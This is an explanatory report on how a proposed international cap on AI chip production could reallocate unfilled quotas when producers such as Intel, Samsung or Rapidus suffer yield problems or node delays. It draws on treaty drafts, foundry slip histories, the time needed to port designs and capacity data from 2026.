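# Reallocating unfilled AI chip quotas when a producer's yields or node schedule slip

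## What is an AI chip quota, and how could one go unfilled?

No government or international body limits how many AI chips the world may make. An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. Some researchers want a treaty to limit production, partly because few factories can make the chips, which makes output easier to count and restrict than software or research. The treaty would set a cap on total world output over a period, such as a year, and a quota would be the part of the cap that one producer may make. A producer whose manufacturing process failed or ran late would make less than its quota allowed, and somebody would have to decide what happens to the difference, called the shortfall.

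Nobody has run a scheme like this for chips, so any claim about how one would work is an inference from today's chip industry or from quotas on other goods.

The closest existing rules to an AI chip quota govern sales rather than output. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that those controls depend on a chip's performance and on who receives it. A draft US rule, reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, but it also did not limit the number of chips.

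### Who has proposed limiting output

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit the largest training runs and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. Under Article VI, the treaty's Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits are meant to prevent breakout, in which a country stockpiles chips, leaves the treaty and builds superintelligence before anyone can respond. They should still leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. Article VI also halts production at any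 factory that inspectors cannot monitor.

Article VI caps the total but does not divide it into quotas for producers, and it has no rule for chips that a producer could have made but didn't. Article VIII of the draft might matter a good deal to a struggling producer, though, because it lists advances in AI chip fabrication as restricted research. A technical body decides which restricted research may go ahead under supervision, so on a literal reading, a producer might need permission to fix a failing process.

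*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes the closest thing to a real quota plan. Countries or blocs, such as the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would allocate quotas to their own manufacturers and coordinate the totals through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". The plan borrows from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on projected legitimate use. Chipmakers would need licences and would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would check against factory output and shipping records.

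Under this plan, a producer that exceeded its quota or falsified data could face fines, lose its licence or lose access to chipmaking tools. There is no consequence for producing too little. Governments could revise quotas as risks, demand, stockpiles or geopolitics changed, but the plan does not list a producer's shortfall as a reason to do so. The plan also does not address a complication of allocating quotas by country. If Samsung fell short, its unused quota would presumably revert to South Korea, which has no second maker of leading processors, so reallocating it would mean giving it to another country.

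The 2026 proposals mostly monitor chip production rather than limit it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six would track chip production and only two, the two just described, would cap it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, lists close tracking of new chips among its key elements, so that only monitored data centres receive them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), an earlier catalogue of options, included factory inspections to verify that a plant does not exceed a maximum number of chips.

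Other proposals target different points in the chain. Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, prefers caps and taxes on the computing power that AI companies spend on research, and warns of the economic consequences of preventing new chip factories. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US Congress in March, would stop the construction of new data centres. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development. The essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* goes furthest, arguing for eliminating advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which would leave no quotas to fill.

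So two texts contain a production cap, one of them contains quotas, and neither has a rule for an unfilled share.

### How an AI chip is made

Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, it coats the surface with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it and etches the pattern into the material. According to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), this can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. The machines that project the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* puts their price at about 200 million dollars each. The industry usually measures a fab's capacity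 in wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production in a month.

Each wafer carries many copies of the same circuit. The manufacturer cuts them apart, and each piece is a die. A node is a generation of the manufacturing process, with a name like 3 nm, 2 nm or Intel 18A. These names are no longer measurements of any particular part of the circuit. A newer node generally packs more transistors into the same area, so a die can do more computing or use less power.

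Yield is the share of dies that work. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a fab starts 10,000 wafers and each holds 60 large AI dies. It gets 480,000 working dies at a yield of 80 percent but only 240,000 at 40 percent, for the same machine time and about the same materials. To get 480,000 at the lower yield, it would have to start 20,000 wafers, which it can do only if it has enough spare machines.

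To become an AI chip, a working processor die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies and has to sit very close to the processor. Advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates this step, calls its version CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield, and count three producers of HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Testing and assembly into servers follow packaging.

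### Who can make one

The best-known AI chip companies design chips but do not own fabs. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all pay a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. A production quota would therefore bind the foundry, not the chip's designer. Intel is a partial exception, since it both designs and makes chips.

TSMC is by far the largest foundry, or contract chipmaker. It took 75 percent of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung took 6.4 percent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, about 5 percent. Neither Intel nor Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, appears in the ranking under its own name. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports similar shares for the previous quarter, with TSMC at 72.5 percent,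 Samsung at 5.9 percent and SMIC at 5.4 percent.

These are shares of revenue from every kind of chip, including the cheap ones in cars and televisions, so they are a poor guide to how a cap on AI chips would be divided. TSMC's lead is wider in the advanced processors used in AI chips. Scher and colleagues put its share at around 90 percent in late 2025, and noted that most AI chips came from versions of its 5 nm node, which perhaps two or three plants could run. They also noted that China's own emerging supply chain makes some significant AI chips.

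Competition looks stronger at the newest node, but Intel's and Samsung's first products there don't show that either company could deliver large AI dies in volume to an outside customer. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that both companies had 2 nm-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. Those products were Intel's Panther Lake, a laptop processor, and Samsung's Exynos 2600, a phone processor, and each company designed its own. Rapidus is still trying to get its first node into mass production.

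### Why a quota might go unfilled

A quota goes unfilled only if it is larger than what its holder can make and sell. If the cap were well below today's output, as it might be under a limit that allowed only replacement and modest growth, a big foundry would have idle machines and could make up for a bad yield by starting more wafers. The producers most at risk of falling short would be those whose quotas counted on a fab still under construction or a node that had not yet worked at scale.

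Four different things could then go wrong, and they call for different treatment.

The simplest way for a quota to go unfilled is low yield. The fab runs, but too many dies fail. The shortfall is partial, and nobody knows its exact size until the finished wafers are tested. It also tends to shrink as engineers process more wafers and find and remove the causes of defects. A rule that permanently cut a producer's quota after one bad year would hit hardest in the first year of a new process, when yields are usually lowest.

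When a node is late, the process is not ready for volume production at all, so any quota that depends on it goes unfilled, possibly for more than a year. The company normally knows months ahead, though, so it could announce the shortfall early enough for someone else to use the quota. The effect of a delay also depends on what the cap counts. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the MIRI treaty measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. If a production cap used the same unit, a foundry that used an older node instead could make the planned number of chips and still miss its quota, because each chip would have less computing capacity.

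A quota could also go unfilled because the producer has too few customers. Lapedus, in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*, described Samsung and Intel in late 2025 as "scrambling" for outside 2 nm business while their yields remained questionable. A cap could ease this problem. Once TSMC had filled its own quota, it would have to turn buyers away, and some of them would probably accept a worse process rather than go without chips. If the rule reallocated Samsung's or Intel's unfilled quota to TSMC, those buyers could stay with TSMC, and the weaker foundry would lose its best chance of winning them.

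The last cause is a shortage outside the foundry. The foundry may have good dies but no memory or packaging slot for them, or it may lack one of several hundred chemicals. Whether reallocating the quota helps depends on how many producers the shortage affects. A fire at one supplier might stop a single producer and leave the others able to take over its quota. A general shortage of HBM would affect every AI chip producer, because they all rely on the same three memory makers, so moving quota from one foundry to another would produce no extra chips. This is a real possibility. Counterpoint Research reports that demand for both advanced nodes and advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026.

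The causes of an unfilled quota can be hard to separate. Counterpoint Research describes better yield on Samsung's 2 nm process as the key to winning advanced orders, so an empty Samsung production line could be classified as a yield problem or a lack of customers, depending on who reported it. If the rule treated some causes more leniently than others, producers would have a reason to report those causes. The GAIN AI Act, a US bill to put American buyers of AI chips ahead of foreign ones, raised a similar difficulty. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act Would Undermine US AI Preeminence* objected that order backlogs can arise for reasons wholly outside a chip company's control, such as its dependence on another company's factory, and that the bill would invite regulators to second-guess the company's forecasts.

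Whatever the cause, an agreement could do four things with the shortfall:

- Reallocate it for one period: other producers may make the missing chips now, and the original quotas return afterwards.
- Reallocate it for good: other producers keep the extra quota, and the holder that fell short has a smaller one from then on.
- Carry it over: the holder may make the missing chips in a later period, on top of its normal quota.
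- Retire it: nobody makes the missing chips, and world output for the period ends up below the cap.

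## How often have Samsung, Intel and Rapidus missed their plans?

Intel and Samsung have missed their plans often enough that any agreement giving them quotas should allow for shortfalls. Every Intel node from 10 nm to 18A, except refinements of an existing process, reached products late or not at all. Samsung has tended to start production on schedule and then struggle to make working chips in quantity. Rapidus has no record yet because its first deadline is in 2027.

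The table below lists the main cases, with two from TSMC for comparison. Late nodes get far more press coverage than those that arrive on time, so the table can't show how often nodes slip. It is better evidence of how long slips last.

| Project | Promised date | Actual date | Length of slip | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 10 nm | 2016 | Volume in 2019 | About 3 years | Years of rework on the process |
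| Intel 7 nm (later "Intel 4") | First processor around mid-2022 | December 2023 | About 18 months | A simpler process that used more extreme ultraviolet light |
| Intel 20A | 2024 | Never | No end | Intel cancelled it and went straight to 18A |
| Intel 18A | Ready late 2024, volume in 2025 | First products January 2026 | Up to a year or so | Intel fixed performance first, then raised yield month by month |
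| Samsung 3 nm | First half of 2022 | June 2022; first Samsung phone processor July 2025 | None at the start, then 3 years to a phone processor | Slow improvement in yield |
| Samsung's Taylor fab | Second half of 2024 | Mass production due in 2027 | At least 2 years | A large order from Tesla |
| Samsung 2 nm | 2025 | 2025 | None at the start | Yield still a problem in late 2026 |
| Tesla's AI6 chip at Samsung | About mid-2027 | Volume expected in late 2027 | About 6 months | Not over |
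| Samsung 1.4 nm | 2027 | Now planned for 2029 | 2 years | Not over |
| TSMC 3 nm | Second half of 2022 | 29 December 2022 | None, but little output until mid-2023 | Normal ramp |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | 2024, then 2025 | Late 2024 | Little or none | TSMC brought in experienced workers from Taiwan |
| Rapidus 2 nm | 2027 | Not yet due | Unknown | Not applicable |

### Intel

Intel planned to introduce its 10 nm process in 2016. In July 2015 it moved the date to the second half of 2017, and in April 2018 it moved volume production to 2019. The process was unusually ambitious because Intel wanted to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as before without using extreme ultraviolet machines. Engineers therefore had to pattern some layers in several passes, and each pass could introduce more defects.

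In 2015 Intel announced a delay of about a year, and further announcements brought the total to three years. If an agreement had reviewed quotas every year, Intel would have given each review a new date that was never very far off.

Intel's 7 nm process was also late, though by less. In July 2020 Intel told investors that the process's yield was about twelve months behind target and that the first processors would be about six months late, arriving in late 2022 or early 2023. The company then simplified the process and renamed it Intel 4. The first processor went on sale in December 2023, about eighteen months later than originally planned.

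Intel cancelled its next new process, 20A, in September 2024, before it reached customers, and had outside manufacturers make most of the processors planned for it. Intel presented this as good news, claiming that 20A's successor, 18A, was "healthy", "yielding well" and on track to launch in 2025. A reader quotes the announcement in the discussion below Chen (2026), *Intel bit off more than it could chew with 18A process node*.

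Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, gave a different account in June 2026. Intel had expected 18A to be ready for production by late 2024 and to build up volume during 2025, but the first products arrived in January 2026. Chen quotes Zinsner telling a Bank of America conference that "we tried to do too much at once". Zinsner said Intel had also tried to improve the chips' performance and yield at the same time.

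After the chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, left in December 2024, Intel's engineers concentrated first on stabilising performance and then worked on yield. After Lip-Bu Tan took over in 2025, Intel also began sharing production data with its equipment and materials suppliers. Zinsner credited this with a "dramatic difference", though Intel first had to overcome internal resistance. Neither change needed a new invention, so a struggling producer may be able to recover faster than its worst year suggests. But Intel still aimed to reach yields that bring strong profits only by the end of 2027, three years after the original readiness date, although Zinsner believed the company was ahead of that schedule.

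Zinsner also called the trouble with 18A a one-off, which is hard to accept because Intel had also attempted too large a step at 10 nm.

By the middle of 2026, 18A was recovering quickly. In July, Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, relayed a report that Intel had fixed the variation in yield between wafers and that production had reached up to 15,000 wafers a month at both sites. Shilov added that the process was not yet free of problems. Three weeks later, Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) put second-quarter 18A output about 25 percent above target and more than 50 percent above the previous quarter. Intel doesn't publish its internal targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were.

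Outside customers returned much more slowly than output recovered. In September 2024, Zinsner spoke of talks with 12 potential customers for 18A, according to Fortune's *Why Intel is late to the AI game* (2024). In May 2025, he called the volumes that outside customers had committed to "not significant", according to CTech's *Intel CFO*. In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers supplied $293 million of the foundry division's $5.8 billion in revenue, about 5 percent, and the rest came from Intel's own product divisions.

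Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A on 18 November 2026 but did not name it. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, reports that the customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that had entered risk production (small batches that test whether a process is ready for mass production) in June. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had already announced in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P, and Intel did not explain why it called the customer announced in November the first. It took Intel more than two years to get from a dozen conversations to one or two customers. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, notes that Intel disclosed neither the size of the order nor the expected revenue. Three weeks before the announcement, Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*,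 had described the outside customer programmes as unfinished.

Intel's next node, 14A, has so far run ahead of expectations. In September 2025, Manufacturing Dive reported that Intel would wait to see customer demand before building 14A capacity. By July 2026 Intel had fully committed to the node, with risk production of its own chips due in the second half of 2027 and high volume in 2028. Intel also met a small deadline in October 2026, when it released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, the files customers need to design chips for the process, as planned (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*). Its results did not identify a new outside customer that would use 14A in high volume.

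Zinsner claimed in August that defects on 14A were falling faster than on any Intel process since 22 nm, more than a decade earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* points out that this compares the rate of improvement, not the number of defects, and that Intel may count defects differently now. Intel was also optimistic about 18A a few months before it was due to be ready, a later stage than 14A had reached. The 14A figures are encouraging, but basing a 2028 quota on them would be unwise.

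### Samsung

Samsung (2022) announced "initial production" at 3 nm on 30 June 2022, within the period it had promised. It was the first company to use a new kind of transistor at that node, in which the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel the current flows through. Samsung claimed the process used 45 percent less power than its 5 nm process.

Samsung met its mid-2022 date for starting 3 nm production, but a quota based on 3 nm chips from that date would have gone largely unfilled. Samsung did not publish its 3 nm yields. Estimates that circulated in the Korean press and among stockbrokers in 2023 and 2024 ranged from about 20 to about 60 percent, depending on the date and the version of the process. Samsung's own 3 nm phone processor, the Exynos 2500, missed the January 2025 launch of the Galaxy S25 phones and first appeared in a folding phone that July, three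 years after production began.

Samsung lost customers too. Qualcomm moved its flagship phone processors from Samsung's 4 nm process to TSMC in 2022, and Google moved its Pixel phone processor to TSMC's 3 nm process in 2025. Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years*, reports that the foundry division had lost billions of dollars every year since 2022 because it could not attract enough orders to pay for its fabs.

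The same shortage of orders held up Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas. In November 2021, Samsung planned to have it operating in the second half of 2024, but construction stalled through 2024 and into 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* cites reports that attributed the delay to a lack of committed customers and poor yields on the node planned for the fab. The two problems probably made each other worse, since Samsung gets less practice running a process that has few customers.

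A $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip, signed in July 2025, revived the project. In April 2026, Samsung held a ceremony for the arrival of the machines. It aims for trial production by the end of 2026, mass production in 2027 and eventually about 50,000 wafer starts a month. The AI6 has reportedly already slipped by about six months because an engineering run on Samsung's 2 nm line was delayed.

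Samsung's 2 nm process followed the pattern of its 3 nm process, though less severely. Mass production began in 2025, as planned, but in August 2026 Tom's Hardware gave a reported yield of around 55 percent, below what Samsung needs to run its advanced nodes at a profit. That figure comes from the press, not from Samsung. According to the same outlet, Samsung has also moved its 1.4 nm node to 2029, two years later than first planned, though it gave plenty of notice of the delay.

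Orders still improved during 2026. *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Samsung said on its July earnings call that it expected its 2 nm project wins to more than double over the year. Samsung was also negotiating with Broadcom, which designs AI chips for other companies. In September, *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* (Wang, 2026) reported that Samsung was trying to win back part of Qualcomm's flagship business, with price and yield unsettled. In October, *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) argued that Broadcom's potential orders and the delivery schedule for another Tesla chip, the AI5, depended on the Taylor fab's performance. On 2 December, *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) reported that Amazon and Google were also considering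 Samsung. Most of these are talks rather than contracts, and in nearly every case the outcome depends on yield.

Samsung's fabs are filling up faster than its yield is improving. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung Foundry targets 100% utilization amid booming 2nm AI chip orders*, reported that the company aims to use all its capacity in the second half of 2026. Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle*, thought Samsung could come close, after a long period of underuse.

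But utilization measures how many wafers a fab processes, regardless of how many working chips they yield. Raising the yield from 55 to 70 percent would give 27 percent more working chips from the same wafers. Full utilization might even make a shortfall harder to avoid, because the fab has no idle machines to make replacements for bad dies.

### TSMC and Rapidus

TSMC has slow starts too. It promised volume production at 3 nm in the second half of 2022 and announced the start of production on 29 December. The node first appeared in TSMC's reported revenue in the third quarter of 2023, at 6 percent of wafer sales. As with Samsung, a 2022 quota that depended on the new node would have gone almost entirely unfilled. However, TSMC reached real volume about three quarters after its announcement, compared with three years for Samsung.

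TSMC's first fab in Arizona is the one case here in which a producer announced a long delay and then largely avoided it. TSMC had planned to start production there in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024. If an agreement had reallocated the fab's quota for late 2024 because of the 2023 announcement, TSMC would not have been allowed to use the fab when it was ready.

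Rapidus is harder to judge because it has not yet reached the stage at which Samsung and Intel got into trouble, which is getting a working process to produce mostly good dies across thousands of wafers. A group of large Japanese companies founded it in 2022, with heavy government funding and 2 nm technology from IBM, and it aims for mass production in 2027. It has kept to its schedule so far, starting a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and announcing working prototype transistors that July.

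Even if Rapidus started mass production on time in 2027, its yields would probably be low. Samsung's reported 2 nm yield was 55 percent after three years of making the same kind of transistor at 3 nm and another year at 2 nm, on top of decades of manufacturing experience. Rapidus would be running its first commercial process. If a cap took effect in the next few years and gave Rapidus a quota equal to its planned output, that quota would be among the most likely to go unfilled.

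### Where the yield figures come from

Chipmakers treat yields as trade secrets, so few of the figures above come from the companies. The clearest company figure is from Tan, who said in November 2026 that 18A yield was "now at 70%". *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) also reported this figure. As Rojas points out, Tan did not specify which measure of yield he meant.

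The press figures are weaker evidence. In July 2026, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) repeated a rumour that 18A yield had reached 85 percent. The figure supposedly came from research by the investment bank KeyBanc, which had reached the press through internet users. Four months later, Intel's chief executive gave a figure 15 points lower. The two figures might measure different things, such as yields on different products, but the rumour was probably wrong. Samsung's 55 percent at 2 nm and all the 3 nm estimates are similarly weak, since Samsung has confirmed none of them.

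Even an honest figure means little without the size of the die. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, which assumes that defects fall at random, the yield is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where *A* is the area of the die in square centimetres and *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre. Intel gave a value of *D* below 0.40 for 18A in September 2024. At exactly 0.40, a phone-sized die of 1 square centimetre would have a yield of about 67 percent. A die of 8 square centimetres, roughly the size of Nvidia's H100, would have a yield of about 4 percent.

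Real AI chips have much higher yields than that, because designers include spare circuits and sell chips with some parts switched off, and 18A has improved since 2024. But larger chips still have lower yields. Intel's Panther Lake and Samsung's Exynos 2600 are far smaller than the largest AI processors, so a yield of 55 or 70 percent on chips like these would overstate how much of an AI chip quota the same fab could fill.

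### How long slips last, and how often producers recover

Most of these producers eventually brought out a working product. Three of Intel's four troubled nodes reached the market. Samsung got its 3 nm process into a phone, and Taylor now has machines and a customer. Recovery within a year was less common. The delays to Intel's 10 nm and 7 nm processes, to Taylor and to Samsung's 1.4 nm node all exceed a year, while 18A and the AI6 have slipped by about a year or less.

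Samsung and Intel also had the money to keep trying. Tom's Hardware notes that Samsung's foundry shares a division with a memory business that is earning record profits and has covered the foundry's losses for years. Intel has its own processors to sell, and raised $23 billion from investors in 2026. Rapidus has no other business and depends largely on the Japanese government, so a delay as long as Intel's or Samsung's might force it to close.

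The length of a slip matters to a rule that works year by year. Suppose a hypothetical producer has a quota of 100,000 chips a year, all of which depend on a new node. If the node is two quarters late, the shortfall is about 50,000 chips in the first year and nothing afterwards. Carry-over could work if the producer can make 150,000 chips in the second year. If the node is three years late, as Intel's 10 nm was, the shortfall is 300,000 chips, and the producer would have to make 400,000 chips in the fourth year, four times its normal output, to catch up.

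A rule that permanently removed quota after one bad year would work badly in both cases. In the short slip, it would penalize a producer that was about to recover. In the long one, the producer could not use the quota for two more years, but would need it back once the node worked.

The agreement also couldn't rely on the announced length of a delay. Intel announced a six-month delay at 7 nm that became eighteen months, and most of the postponement TSMC announced in Arizona didn't happen. Reallocating a shortfall one year at a time avoids having to guess the full length, since each decision needs a forecast only for the year ahead. It still depends on the producer giving notice. Intel gave about two years' notice that its 7 nm processors would be late. But only months before the original readiness date for 18A, Intel publicly described that process as healthy and on track, and its finance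 chief gave the full explanation almost two years later.

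## Could another producer make the missing chips?

Another producer probably couldn't make the missing chips in today's market, because TSMC, the only foundry making large AI dies in high volume, has no spare machines. A cap well below current output would change that by leaving some of TSMC's machines idle.

The answer also depends on whether the replacement must be the same chip or just provide the same computing capacity. If Samsung failed to make Tesla's AI6 chip, another foundry would probably need two years or more to make it. But a foundry with idle machines could replace the lost computing capacity within months by making more of a chip it already produces, such as an Nvidia processor. This would restore world output but leave Tesla without its chips.

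### What moving a design takes

The logical description of a chip, meaning what its circuits compute, mostly carries over from one foundry to another. The physical layout has to be redone because each foundry has its own transistors and its own design rules, such as how close together two wires may run. Moving a design takes roughly the following steps, some of which can overlap. The durations are rough estimates because companies rarely publish them.

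1. Learning the process (3 to 12 months). The foundry supplies a design kit with its rules and models of its transistors. The designer also needs ready-made blocks that suit the process, such as the circuit that connects the processor to its memory. If nobody has built a block for that process yet, someone has to design and test it first.
2. Redesigning the layout (6 to 12 months). Engineers place and wire billions of transistors again, then check speed, power use and compliance with the rules.
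3. Making test wafers (4 to 6 months). The foundry makes a set of masks, which carry the pattern for each layer, and runs the first wafers through the fab.
4. Testing and qualification (3 to 9 months). Engineers look for faults and check that the chip will last, typically by running samples hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A serious fault means new masks and new wafers.
5. Raising output (3 to 12 months or more). The foundry starts production wafers and improves the yield.

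Together these steps take about one and a half to four years. TSMC's own figures are higher. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a customer needs two to three years to learn to use an advanced process fully, and that production takes another one to two years to build up after the product is approved. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei estimated the total at about five years.

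Wei was answering questions about losing customers to Samsung and Intel, so he had a reason to make switching sound slow. But Samsung's deals aren't much faster. Tesla's AI6 is due to take more than two years from contract to volume production. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly in Talks with AMD for 2028 CPU Production* describes talks in mid-2026 about chips that Samsung would make two years later.

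The supply of skilled engineers is another limit. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows* that Samsung might hire outside help with the physical design of one part of a Google AI chip, because demand for its 2 nm process had stretched its own staff. If an agreement sent several designs to a new foundry at once, some would probably have to wait.

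### Companies that have switched

Judging by announcement and sale dates, Qualcomm's switch from Samsung to TSMC looks fastest. It announced the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a phone processor that Samsung made at 4 nm, on 30 November 2021. On 20 May 2022 it announced the Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, a nearly identical design that TSMC made at 4 nm, and phones containing it went on sale that July, less than eight months after the first announcement. The switch itself must have taken longer, because Qualcomm would have needed a layout for TSMC by about autumn 2021, before the Samsung version reached shops, to leave time for test wafers, testing and production. Qualcomm had also used TSMC for earlier flagship processors, so it already knew the foundry well.

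Nvidia has used both TSMC and Samsung without moving a finished chip between them. In 2020 it launched the A100, a data-centre chip, on TSMC's 7 nm process, and the GeForce RTX 30 gaming chips on Samsung's 8 nm process. TSMC made the next generation of gaming chips, which launched in October 2022. Nvidia changed foundry when it was introducing new designs, which needed a new layout anyway. When gaming chips ran short in 2021, it brought back the RTX 2060, a 2019 chip for which TSMC already had a working design and process, rather than port the RTX 30 to TSMC. A foundry that received a reallocated AI chip quota would probably also make more of a chip it already knew how to make.

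Switching to another producer depends heavily on preparation, as Intel's case shows. In March 2021, Intel announced that outside foundries would make some of its core processors from 2023. TSMC made the main 3 nm processor dies for two Intel products launched in autumn 2024, Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake. Intel was able to start selling Arrow Lake processors a month after cancelling its 20A node only because it had designed a TSMC version long before. Intel was still buying from TSMC in 2026, as Wei confirmed in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

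A customer can also design versions of a chip for two foundries from the start. Apple did so in 2015 with the A9 phone processor, which Samsung made at 14 nm and TSMC at 16 nm. Elon Musk said in late 2025 that Tesla would have both foundries make slightly different versions of its AI5 chip. If one foundry fails, the customer waits only as long as it takes to get more wafers from the other. But the customer has to pay for the physical design twice, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars at an advanced node, so few companies do it.

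### Spare capacity in late 2026

TSMC's 3 nm process is the most crowded. In June, Tsai (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year as Samsung faces Intel* that customers were waiting more than a year for 3 nm orders. If TSMC received a one-year quota increase and put the new orders at the back of that queue, the extra quota would expire before the chips arrived.

Voltgrid News' *Samsung 2nm Reportedly Eyed for Graviton 6, Axion 3 Orders From 2028* (2026) reports brokers' estimates that unmet demand for TSMC's 3 nm process will reach about 600,000 wafers this year. Making that many wafers would take Samsung's Taylor fab a full year at its full planned size. The brokers also expect TSMC's 3 nm capacity to grow by about 40 percent in 2027, with Nvidia taking 55 to 60 percent of the output.

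Estimates of unmet demand may be too high, because customers who expect a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. Wei told investors in July that every customer was truthful about its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Still, TSMC called the gap between demand and supply very big. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that in October Wei could not say whether the gap would widen or narrow.

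TSMC's 2 nm process offers little relief, even though its output is growing fast. *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026) reported that phone chip designers were moving to 2 nm partly to escape the queue for 3 nm. TSMC expects to more than double its yearly 2 nm capacity in 2027, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's report on its October earnings call. The company is even discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, the chip factory Musk's companies plan to build, provided TSMC runs the plant.

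Faster construction wouldn't help within a year. TSMC says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. The only new plants that could add supply in 2027 are the ones it has nearly finished: a 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, due in the first half of the year, and one in Arizona, due in the third quarter. TSMC is also converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm production. This is quicker than building a fab, but it reduces capacity for the many AI chips that still use versions of the 5 nm node.

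Samsung and Intel have little spare capacity either. Samsung's fabs are nearly full, and Intel uses nearly all of its 18A output for its own processors. TSMC described demand for most mature nodes as weak, so some older fabs have room, but they can't make competitive AI processors.

The clearest sign of the shortage is that TSMC's customers are looking for other producers. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* passed on a report in June that Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and the Chinese carmaker BYD had placed orders with Samsung or were negotiating. In December, Lee linked Amazon's and Google's interest in Samsung to a bottleneck at TSMC's 2 nm node. The details suggest that Samsung will not soon take over much of TSMC's AI work. Voltgrid News identifies the chips as Amazon's Graviton 6 and Google's Axion 3, which are general-purpose server processors, not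 AI chips. Volume production at Samsung would not start before 2028, and none of the three companies has confirmed any talks.

*Google weighs Samsung's role in next AI chip as TSMC capacity tightens* (Li, 2026) reported in June that Google was considering having Samsung make only part of a future AI chip. According to TechNews' *消息指台積電持續生產 Google TPU 邏輯核心，三星 2 奈米則代工元件* (2026), TSMC would keep the logic core, which does most of the computing, and Samsung would make another component at 2 nm. Splitting a chip this way spreads the work without moving the die that is hardest to make, but a failure at either foundry could hold up the whole chip.

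### Packaging and memory

In July, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. Machines for testing finished chips were also in short supply.

Packaging is easier to move than die production, though. A customer can buy dies from TSMC and have another company package them. Wei welcomed Intel's competing packaging technology, EMIB-T, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. So Intel might help fill another producer's shortfall even if its own process could not make the dies. The largest packages may be an exception. In October, 张 reported Wei's claim that only TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

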